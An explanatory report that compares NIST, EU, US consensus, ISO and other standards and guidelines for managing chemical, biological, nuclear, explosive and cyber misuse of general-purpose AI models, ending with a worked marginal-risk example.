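# Technical standards for general-purpose AI models: proposed measures against CBRNE and cyber misuse

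## What is a technical standard for general-purpose AI, and who writes one?

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data to� do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model that can teach a student biology or find a fault in a programmer's code could also help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Standards bodies, government agencies and research groups have proposed measures that developers should take against such misuse. Few of these documents are technical standards in the strict sense, and they differ considerably in who wrote them and how binding they are.

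CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons or materials. Many AI documents use CBRN instead, leaving out explosives. For example, the European Union's list of large-scale risks that makers of the most advanced models must address includes CBRN risks and cyber offence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

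Cyber misuse means using a model to find or exploit weaknesses in other people's computer systems. When standards committees write "cybersecurity", they often mean protecting the model itself from attack, which is a separate problem. A cybersecurity requirement for AI may therefore not address cyber misuse at all.

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse of a model. Examples include training a model to decline harmful requests and checking who a customer is. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is also a safeguard, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement.

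### Four kinds of document

ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards organisations, define a standard as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The definition comes from their joint guide and appears in the *standard* (2013) entry of Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary. Most of what people call AI safety standards don't meet this definition because they lack consensus, approval by a recognised body, or both.

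Consensus standards come from committees open to companies, public authorities, academics and civil society groups. Internationally, ISO and the IEC run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 works on AI. Europe has three recognised standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the subject, JTC 21 writes the standards that support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

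In the United States, the corresponding committee is INCITS, which is accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). In June 2026, INCITS opened project 594, on a framework for managing the risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. ANSI's invitation to participants, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), lists the possible creation of advanced cybersecurity or biological threats among the risks.

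European standards give certain verbs fixed meanings. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A company claiming to follow a standard must meet all its requirements but can depart from its recommendations.

Government guidelines do not require consensus. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes drafts, invites public comment and decides what to change. The NIST misuse guidelines, a January 2025 draft on managing misuse of the most capable models, are one example, and companies can choose whether to follow them.

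NIST has also begun a "zero drafts" project, in which it collects views on a topic, publishes a concept paper and then a draft standard, and offers the result to a standards organisation as the starting point for a new project. ANSI reported that the first zero draft came out in July 2026, with comments open until 16 September. It covers public documentation of AI datasets and models, so the project has not yet produced anything specifically on weapons or cyber misuse.

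In the EU, a code of practice is a voluntary text that helps companies meet existing legal obligations. The Commission organises the drafting and then decides whether to endorse the result. The relevant code for general-purpose models is the EU Code of Practice of July 2025.

Research catalogues have the least formal standing. Academics and non-profit groups compile these lists of risks and possible measures against them, partly for standards committees to draw on. No one has to follow a catalogue, and its contents gain formal standing only if experts on a committee use them in a standard.

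### From proposal to published standard

A consensus standard starts with a proposal for a new project. For standards that support an EU law, a formal request from the Commission sets the work in motion, and Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, a guide last updated in July 2025, divide the European route into six steps:

1. The Commission issues a request, which names the parts of the law that need standards and sets a delivery date. CEN and CENELEC can refuse, but they usually accept even when they doubt that they can meet the date.
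2. Working groups of technical experts write the draft. They must agree unanimously or, failing that, reach consensus before it can go further.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote on the complete draft, a stage that goes by the name of enquiry.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission assesses it against the request and the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

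CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who draft the standards; any pay or travel money comes from employers or other backers in the experts' home countries. Confidentiality rules forbid the experts to disclose working drafts. They build on existing ISO and IEC texts where they can, partly because a World Trade Organization agreement prevents countries from using standards to block trade. But the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on AI management systems, do not match the quality management system in the AI Act, so the Commission asked for a separate European standard.

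National disagreements emerge during the enquiry stage, when one country may want a stricter clause than another. The working group can look for a compromise, or reject a country's comment and risk a "no" from that country in the formal vote. It can also drop the disputed passage, as Pouget and colleagues point out, but the standard may then cover less than the Commission asked for.

The Commission itself probably checks finished AI standards against the law, though accounts differ. Each harmonised standard has a Z annex that matches its clauses to legal provisions, and Bisconti and Galisai write that independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine it. Pouget and colleagues write that the Commission decided to make the assessment itself for the AI Act. The Commission's FAQ supports this second account, since it describes the Commission's own review and does not mention consultants.

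The quality management standard illustrates the pace of this work. The Commission adopted its request for AI standards in May 2023 with a deadline of 30 April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed enquiry would not need a formal vote, with any comments left for the next version. The boards aimed to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The quality management draft was then about to enter enquiry, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. Nine months from enquiry to adoption is quick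 for a European standard. Development takes six years on average, which a Commission proposal would cut to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*.

### What a harmonised standard does in law

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requested and then cited in the Official Journal. Following one creates a presumption of conformity. If a company shows that its product complies with the standard, authorities and courts presume that the product meets the corresponding legal requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to prove that it doesn't. A standard published by CEN and CENELEC does not have this legal effect until the Commission cites it.

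A company that follows the standard must still obey the law itself, but according to Bisconti and Galisai, it does not have to defend its own approach point by point. It may instead ignore the standard and work from its own reading of the legal text, but it then loses the presumption.

Pouget and colleagues use Article 9 of the AI Act to show what a standard could add. The article requires providers of high-risk AI systems (those in sensitive uses such as medical devices or hiring) to reduce risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who must find it acceptable or how to judge this. A standard could specify who takes part in the judgement, which methods are suitable for estimating the remaining risk, and which hazards a competent provider should already know about.

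A food safety standard can go further and set a numerical limit, such as a maximum lead content in parts per million. Pouget and colleagues think the drafters of AI standards are unlikely to do the same, because AI products are too varied and nobody has decades of experience with them. They expect standards that prescribe procedures and leave room for expert judgement. This seems at least as likely for the misuse of general-purpose models to make weapons, because there are few past cases from which to derive a threshold.

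The presumption of conformity also applies only to what the standard covers. If a harmonised standard covers half of a legal requirement, a company that follows it has to show by other means that it meets the other half. If a working group drops a disputed passage at the enquiry stage, the presumption won't apply to what that passage covered.

### The European gap for general-purpose models

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, both general-purpose models and high-risk systems can qualify for the presumption of conformity. Article 40, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, requires the Commission to request standards covering all the requirements for high-risk systems, but it requires requests covering the obligations on general-purpose models only "as applicable". This wording gives the Commission considerable freedom over when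 to request them.

The Commission has so far chosen to wait. Its request to CEN and CENELEC lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, all for high-risk AI systems. Cybersecurity here means protecting the system itself from attack. None of the ten areas covers people using a general-purpose model to build weapons or attack someone else's network.

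Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in November 2025 that the Commission was delaying standards for general-purpose models to test the existing code of practice first. He reported that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030, by which time changes in technology and law could have made the standards less relevant. As of early October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have requested such standards, and its FAQ describes the standards in progress as specific to high-risk systems.

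Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the duty to address CBRN and cyber risks from the most advanced ones. No standards support these rules. JTC 21 is instead writing standards for the Act's high-risk rules, which do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

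The EU Code of Practice temporarily takes the place of a harmonised standard. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as adopted, lets providers of models with systemic risk rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

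However, following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. This probably makes little difference in dealings with the regulator, since the Commission both endorsed the Code and enforces the rules. It could matter more in court, where a judge would not have to presume that a company following the Code had met the law.

Where standards are missing, the Commission can also issue "common specifications", official requirements that stand in for them. Compliance with these brings a presumption of conformity for general-purpose models too (SpringLex, 2024). Pouget and colleagues noted that by mid-2025 the Commission had given no public sign that it meant to use this power.

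### NIST's AI centre and its three names

Much of the US government's work on AI misuse comes from one centre inside NIST. The centre has had three names, all of which appear in documents still in use. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order from President Biden. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its tasks were to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and convene a consortium of outside organisations. The NIST misuse guidelines date from this period.

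On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The tasks listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) depart less from the institute's earlier work than his words suggest. CAISI was to help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to evaluate foreign models, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation by other governments, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

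Work on weapons risks has continued under the new management. In May 2026 NIST announced it was restarting the consortium's Chemical and Biological Security Task Group so members could share methods for measuring and evaluating AI in that area.

The centre's latest name follows from a change of vocabulary across the US government. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, does not mention the centre or require agencies to alter older documents.

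The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its tasks, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The order keeps the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence for now, so "SI" in new NIST documents covers the same technology as "AI" in older ones.

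## Which documents address CBRNE and cyber harms, and what does each cover?

The NIST misuse guidelines give the most detailed guidance on weapons and cyber misuse, but they cover only chemical, biological and cyber misuse in detail. The EU Code of Practice has more legal weight but contains less about any one type of weapon. Most other documents mention some of these weapons in a list of risks, and very few mention explosives.

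### The NIST misuse guidelines

NIST's guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), cover deliberate use of a model to harm public safety or national security. The current version is a second public draft with a 21-page main text and five appendices. Its examples of misuse include developing CBRN weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

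The guidelines apply to "dual-use foundation models", a term from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of these tasks: helping non-experts make or use CBRN weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software weaknesses, and evading human control. A model still meets the definition if its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests or added other safeguards.

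NIST excludes smaller models built for a single field, although it acknowledges that people can misuse them too. This gap matters most in biology, where specialised models can design proteins. NIST calls such models an important potential source of risk but leaves them for separate treatment. The main text also excludes accidental harm, but the appendix on chemical and biological misuse suggests that developers could consider unintentional harm by researchers without enough safety expertise.

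Within this scope, NIST focuses on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. A developer should therefore compare its model with the tools attackers already have, including other AI models.

NIST's document is mainly for the companies that first develop a model, because they control its initial release and know the most about its design. A shorter section covers eight other groups, including cloud providers, app stores, academics, government agencies and the public. For example, a platform that hosts models for download can ban harmful uses in its terms of service and report evidence of misuse. Members of the public can report incidents to the police, to the companies involved or to an incident database.

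NIST also lists seven reasons why managing misuse risk is difficult. One is that a model is only part of the threat, since an attacker often also needs equipment, materials and a way to deliver the weapon. Existing controls on dangerous materials may affect the real risk much more than a developer's safeguards do. Another reason is that developers may lack access to the right experts, because information about chemical and biological weapons is often closely guarded.

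### Seven objectives and twenty practices

The core of the guidelines is a set of seven objectives, which NIST divides into twenty practices:

1. **Identify potential misuse risk** (three practices). Before building a model, the developer forecasts what it will be able to do, describes who might misuse it and how, and estimates the likelihood and size of the harm.
2. **Plan to manage misuse risk** (two). The developer matches safeguards to the expected capabilities and sets aside the necessary time and resources.
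3. **Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary** (two). The developer assesses the risk of theft and maintains enough security to prevent it.
4. **Measure misuse risk** (two). The developer tests the model's capabilities and has a "red team", a group that plays the attacker, try to get past the safeguards.
5. **Mitigate misuse risk before deployment** (three). The developer adds safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and changes or delays the release if that risk is too high.
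6. **Monitor and respond to misuse** (five). The developer watches for misuse, prepares for incidents, and gives outsiders ways to report problems, including legal protection and rewards for researchers.
7. **Disclose misuse risk management practices** (three). The developer publishes regular reports and shares information about its methods and about misuse incidents.

The objectives roughly follow a model's life cycle from planning to use, but NIST expects developers to revisit them as they learn more. Planning, security and disclosure can apply at every stage.

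Each practice comes with recommendations on how to carry it out and a list of documents that could show whether the developer did so. For example, one practice under the sixth objective is to respond to incidents of misuse. One recommendation is to run drills for urgent incidents if the level of risk justifies them. The matching document summarizes the response process and who is responsible for each part.

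Developers have considerable freedom in how they use the NIST guidance. Many recommendations begin with "consider", and developers can replace any practice with an alternative. If they do, NIST suggests that they keep similar records and explain why their method works at least as well. One of the firmest recommendations, on model theft, is that developers should build a model whose safety depends on keeping it confidential only if the risk of unauthorised access is low enough. If that risk rises, they should adjust or halt the work until it is under control.

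The guidelines set no numerical limit for acceptable risk. Each developer works from its own risk tolerance, which may reflect its legal duties. An outside assessor could therefore check whether a company had produced the suggested documents, but would struggle to say whether it had passed. This would probably have to change for a standards committee to turn the guidelines into requirements.

### What the appendices add

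The first three appendices, which apply to every type of misuse, contain a glossary, a table of possible safeguards and a table of ways to measure a model's capabilities. The safeguards fall into six groups: improving training, detecting and blocking misuse, limiting access, releasing a model in stages, working with other organisations on real-world protections, and stopping development. NIST advises developers to rely on a safeguard only where they have evidence that it works, because effectiveness varies widely.

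The other two appendices apply the objectives to particular fields. The one on chemical and biological misuse is 16 pages long and covers how to identify, measure and manage the risk. It ends with a table that sorts seven kinds of task by how useful they are for legitimate work. Helping a scientist combine information from many papers has many benefits and some potential for misuse. Laboratory assistance also has significant benefits but greater potential for harm. Spreading a dangerous agent has almost no legitimate use. NIST suggests tighter access controls as the potential harm grows relative to the benefit.

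The appendix covers both biology and chemistry, but it contains much more about biology. NIST describes the risk as arising where AI meets biotechnology, and its examples of suitable experts include virologists, molecular biologists and biodefence specialists. Its discussion of working with suppliers mentions companies that make DNA to order, collections of biological samples, automated laboratories and contract research firms, but not chemical suppliers. A developer worried about chemical weapons would have to adapt much of the advice.

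The appendix on cyber misuse also begins with identifying and measuring risk, but far more public material is available on this subject. Security professionals already publish descriptions of attackers, their methods and the cost of their attacks, and NIST suggests that developers build on these. Developers can also test many cyber skills directly by letting a model attack a realistic but isolated computer system. An equivalent test in biology could itself be dangerous, so NIST usually recommends harmless substitutes.

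This difference affects what developers need from government. NIST expects companies assessing chemical and biological risk to work closely with US agencies, which have information about threats and past incidents that companies can't get elsewhere. For cyber misuse, it puts more emphasis on working with the wider security community. A small developer, or one outside the United States, may therefore find the cyber appendix easier to follow.

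### Did NIST finish the guidelines?

NIST does not appear to have published a final version of the guidelines. The first draft came out in July 2024, and more than 70 experts from industry, academia and civil society commented on it. The second draft followed on 15 January 2025, with comments open until 15 March. According to the accompanying notice, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST had added the appendix on measurement and the two on particular fields, placed more emphasis on marginal risk, and adapted the advice for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

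As of December 2025, the latest event in Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, was the end of the comment period. NIST still listed the guidelines as a current draft on 2 March 2026, but this is weak evidence that they were unfinished, because the same list also includes the first draft, which the second one replaced. By June 2026, the news page of NIST's AI centre featured two later documents in the same series, AI 800-3 on the statistics of model evaluations and AI 800-4 on monitoring models after release, but no final AI 800-1.

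The delay is likely due in part to the change of government in Washington, though NIST does not appear to have given a reason. On 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out, President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the guidelines and supplied their central definition. NIST had also cited an act of Congress and a national security memorandum as grounds for the work, and it kept the comment period open.

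Developers can still use the draft, and standards committees can borrow from it, but anyone who cites it relies on a text that NIST could change or abandon.

### Other NIST documents

In July 2024, NIST released the first draft of the misuse guidelines along with final versions of three other documents. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) reported that the releases met a 270-day deadline in Biden's order. One of the three final documents was the Generative AI Profile, which NIST had issued as a draft in April. It is a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's general voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

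The Generative AI Profile covers twelve risks. One is access to CBRN information or capabilities, and another, information security, includes offensive cyber capabilities. The suggested actions follow the four functions of the wider framework (govern, map, measure and manage), and each is labelled with the risks it addresses. One action is to set up a test plan before developing a highly capable model, then check the model periodically for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities. The profile is final, unlike the misuse guidelines, but it has no separate guidance for each type of CBRN weapon.

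In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which is for organisations that use AI or need to defend themselves against it. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft has three areas of focus: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attacks that rely on AI. The third area addresses cyber misuse by making potential targets more resilient. It does not replace measures that a model's developer could take to prevent the misuse.

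Another project deals with responding to AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on a workshop that more than 400 people attended in May. The report records participants' views on attacks on AI systems and on harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its main guide to responding to computer security incidents, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that a possible second part would deal with misuse.

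### The EU Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the EU Code of Practice. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

The chapter has ten commitments, each with more specific measures. A provider first adopts a framework for managing systemic risks. It then identifies and analyses these risks and decides whether they are acceptable. Two commitments concern safeguards, one for the model's behaviour and one for its security. The rest cover reports to the regulator on each model, responsibility within the company, serious incidents, and record-keeping.

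These steps resemble NIST's seven objectives, but a provider that signs the Code must define in advance the level of risk it will accept and must send its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. Under the NIST guidelines, a developer chooses what to disclose and to whom.

Under the Code, providers must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of human control over a model, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers attacks and accidents, including cases where a model makes it much easier for someone to develop or use a weapon. The cyber entry covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, so help with a minor hack would probably not qualify. The Code does not have separate measures for each type of weapon. Providers apply the same ten commitments to all four risks and work out the technical details themselves.

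### Consensus standards

INCITS project 594 may eventually lead to a US consensus standard that covers some of the same harms. The project is at an early stage, and no draft appears to be public. The only examples in ANSI's invitation are cyber and biological threats, but the invitation doesn't define the standard's scope, which could also include chemical, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

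The people who spoke for the project may indicate where its ideas come from. One public supporter was Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models. ANSI also arranged for him to chair a July 2026 session on the subject with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has written a profile for developers of general-purpose models. Like NIST's Generative AI Profile, it follows the four functions of the AI Risk Management Framework. A committee working on frontier AI could use it as a source.

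Existing international standards give little direct help with weapons. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives general guidance on managing AI risks and leaves each organisation to decide which risks matter to it. It has no section on CBRNE or cyber misuse. The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, has a different purpose because it is for high-risk systems.

### Tests, national frameworks and catalogues

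The AILuminate benchmark, developed by the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how chatbots respond to dangerous requests in twelve categories of hazard. One category, "indiscriminate weapons", covers weapons that can kill many people at once. MLCommons uses the term CBRNE for this category and is unusual in including the "E", which stands for high-yield explosives. Hacking comes under a separate category for non-violent crime. AILuminate can measure how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers, but it does not set out what a developer should do about them.

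China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework mentions the risks that AI could help non-experts obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and that cyberattacks could be automated. It is a policy document that also covers many other harms, and it has much less practical detail on weapons than NIST's appendix.

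Research catalogues also cover a wide range of harms and include experimental safeguards as well as established ones. They aren't tied to a single law, so committees in different countries can use them. Committees can also copy freely from any catalogue in the public domain.

### Coverage compared

In the table below, "detailed" means that a document has guidance specific to that type of harm. "Group actions" means that it suggests measures for a set of harms together, and "named" means that it mentions the harm without separate measures for it. The INCITS entry is based only on the invitation to participants.

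| Document | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear | Explosive | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST misuse guidelines | Detailed | Detailed | Named | Named | Not listed | Detailed |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Group actions | Group actions | Group actions | Group actions | Not listed | Group actions |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (preliminary draft) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | For defenders |
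| EU Code of Practice | Named | Named | Named | Named | Not listed | Named |
| INCITS project 594 | Not listed | Named | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Named |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| MLCommons AILuminate | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| TC260 framework | Named | Named | Not listed | Named | Not listed | Named |

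NIST wrote in its notice that it chose the appendices to help developers apply the guidelines in "high-priority public safety and national security domains". It does not explain in the notice, the main text, or the chemical and biological appendix why radiological and nuclear weapons are not among these domains.

Secrecy may partly explain why NIST has no public appendix on nuclear misuse. Much of the information about nuclear weapons is classified, and NIST assigns the study of sensitive risks in classified settings to government agencies. A public appendix might have had to be too vague to help anyone. NIST also had less existing work to build on for nuclear misuse. For the other fields, it could adapt biology's public rules for research that could be misused and cybersecurity's detailed public descriptions of attacks.

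Physical barriers are another possible reason. A nuclear weapon requires rare, closely controlled materials, and a model's advice does not remove this obstacle. This argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which do not require the same rare materials. If NIST relied on this argument, it should have considered radiological weapons separately.

Explosives appear to have been left out because of inherited wording rather than a deliberate decision. The 2023 executive order used the term CBRN, and NIST adopted its wording and its definition of a dual-use foundation model. The EU Code of Practice also uses CBRN. Neither document gives a reason for leaving explosives out. The focus on marginal risk could justify giving them a lower priority, since information about conventional explosives was available long before AI models, but NIST does not make this argument.

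These documents may still cover explosives. The weapons in NIST's definition are only examples, and the guidelines cover any task at which a model could seriously endanger public safety. The EU Code of Practice also requires providers that sign it to look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies. A developer that found its model gave substantial help with a large bomb could therefore apply either document, but would have to work out its own tests and safeguards for explosives.

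## How is weapons-related risk to be assessed before measures are chosen?

Under the first objective of the NIST misuse guidelines, developers assess misuse risk before they train a model, while they can still change its design and budget for safeguards.

### From forecast to estimate

A developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it studies "proxy models", models already in use that have similar capabilities. NIST recommends starting with widely used and well-studied ones. The developer collects evidence on how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks in practice, and how well their safeguards work. Less similar models can also help. If a weaker model already poses a particular risk, the new one probably will too, so the developer should prioritize measuring that risk.

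The developer then records how it expects the new model to differ from the proxies and how uncertain the forecast is. These forecasts are imprecise because the amount of data and computing power used in training only roughly predicts what a model will be able to do. If the forecast does not rule out a need for stronger safeguards, NIST suggests testing more often during development and planning for additional safeguards.

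A threat profile describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each task, and what harm would follow. One capability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal group and a government might both want a model that finds software weaknesses, but for different purposes. Developers should base profiles on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and have a plan for adding new ones.

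For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how large it would be, in numbers or in words. The factors NIST lists include how many malicious actors exist, what they want, what tools they already have, and how well society can defend itself. Developers should also compare their past estimates with what happened after earlier models came out. This comparison is useful for common harms such as fraud, but weapons attacks are too rare for it to show much about CBRNE misuse.

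### Actors and barriers in chemistry and biology

According to the chemical and biological appendix, US agencies can supply developers with suitable threat profiles. NIST considers detailed profiles necessary mainly for models that could give malicious actors capabilities they cannot already get. For other models, comparing them with proxies is usually enough.

Threat actors fall into two broad groups. State actors often have teams of scientists, specialised facilities and large budgets. Non-state actors usually have less of everything, and NIST suggests three profiles for them:

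- an organised violent group with several members, some money and possible access to facilities
- an individual with advanced scientific training, such as a PhD in a relevant field
- a lone actor or small group with little expertise and few resources

The developer compares these actors on their scientific experience, the time they have, their ability to get materials, and their skill in using AI models. It then considers which barriers each actor faces and whether the model could lower them.

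**Technical barriers** are scientific difficulties, including the need for practical know-how that people normally learn in a laboratory. A model could lower these barriers by giving detailed guidance or helping to find out why an experiment failed.

**Operational barriers** include the need for money, equipment, staff and premises, as well as suppliers' checks on their customers. A model could help someone work out the minimum they need, although it can't provide a laboratory.

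**Motivational barriers** keep people from attempting an attack. People may never have thought of such a weapon, may expect to fail, or may fear that investigators will trace the attack to them. A model could make a complex project look manageable and reduce the need for accomplices.

An actor who overcomes the technical barriers may still fail on the operational ones, so NIST advises developers to consider barriers in combination. Developers can therefore infer little about risk from a model's high score on a biology test until they know what else would stop the actor.

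To decide which scenarios deserve detailed study, developers weigh three factors:

1. **Severity** is the scale of harm if the attack succeeds. Agents that spread from person to person, or for which no reliable treatment exists, can cause harm far beyond the first release.
2. **Counterfactual effect** is the risk the model adds to what the actor could do anyway. It may be small for a professional laboratory that already has the necessary skills.
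3. **Likelihood of overcoming barriers** is the chance that models will gain the capabilities to help an actor past a specific barrier within the period under study. This is more likely for technical barriers than for operational ones.

The same actor can rate high on one of these factors and low on another. A state programme could cause the most severe harm but gain little from a chatbot, while a lone amateur could gain a lot of knowledge and still lack a laboratory. The trained individual may often be the most worrying case, because they need less help to succeed. NIST does not rank the profiles this way and gives no formula for combining the factors. It suggests structured ways to consult experts, such as the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own.

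### Scale and cost in cyber misuse

For cyber misuse, NIST recommends grouping attackers by motivation and sophistication. The main groups are criminals seeking money and hackers working for governments, but there are also political activists and firms that sell attack tools.

The appendix describes three ways in which a model could lead to more successful attacks. "Automation" lets attackers carry out more attacks with the same resources, "attainment" makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and "accessibility" lets more people attempt an attack. Developers should look for the bottlenecks that hold a group back. For example, a target may be safe today only because attacking it isn't worth an expert's time, and automation could make the attack worthwhile.

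The developer also needs to know how reliable the model would have to be to help an attacker. An attacker who can try many times in private can tolerate frequent mistakes, whereas one attacking a closely watched system may get only one attempt. The risk also depends on defences such as email filters and intrusion detection, and on how quickly they adapt.

For common attacks, NIST suggests estimating how much harm a type of attack causes now and how much a model would increase it. Its example is a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time. If a model does this task, each attack takes only 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, the added risk is 25% of the baseline.

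However, harm may not rise in proportion. It may rise less if the extra targets are harder to break into, or more if cheaper attacks attract new attackers. For rare but very damaging attacks, NIST uses the traditional method of multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood.

### Marginal risk: a worked example

The same reasoning applies to a biological attack, although the inputs are much harder to obtain. All the numbers in this example are invented.

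Suppose that without a given model, 20 actors would attempt an attack over ten years, each with a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.01 = 0.20. If a developer releases the model without safeguards, ten more actors try, and everyone's chance of success rises to 1.5%. The expected number is now 30 × 0.015 = 0.45. The marginal risk is the difference, 0.25, or an average of one extra successful attack every 40 years.

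The higher success rate among the original 20 actors accounts for 0.10 of the increase. The ten new actors account for the other 0.15, of which 0.10 would occur even at the old success rate and 0.05 comes from the higher rate. A developer that measured only how much the model helps existing actors would therefore miss 60% of the added risk.

The next table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same.

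| Change to the example | Expected successes without the model | Expected successes with the model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 25 actors would try without the model | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Chance of success without the model is 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| The model attracts no new actors | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chance of success with the model is 3% | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

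If the model attracts no new actors and raises the chance of success only to 1.1%, the marginal risk falls to 0.02. That is 1/35 of the value in the last row, and a developer might have no good evidence for choosing between the two estimates.

Each input is uncertain for different reasons. Intelligence agencies may have some idea of how many actors would attempt an attack without a model, but developers usually don't. The chance of success without a model is hard to estimate because there have been few attacks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the related field of laboratory accidents. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that an accidental release could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and critics disputed even this wide range because it relied on so many assumptions.

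Of the inputs, developers can most directly study the chance of success with the model, by running experiments that compare people with and without its help. Such experiments can't measure how many more people would decide to attempt an attack because of the model. They may show that participants become more confident, but volunteers are a poor guide to the intentions of terrorists.

The example also leaves out severity. If a successful attack would kill 1,000 people without the model and 1,500 with it, expected deaths rise from 200 to 675. The marginal risk is then 475 deaths, compared with 250 if the model made attacks more frequent but no deadlier.

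### What should the baseline be?

Marginal risk depends on what the developer compares its model with. NIST advises including existing AI models in the baseline. This seems reasonable for a single release, because a model that gives an attacker no more help than existing models do probably doesn't make an attack more likely.

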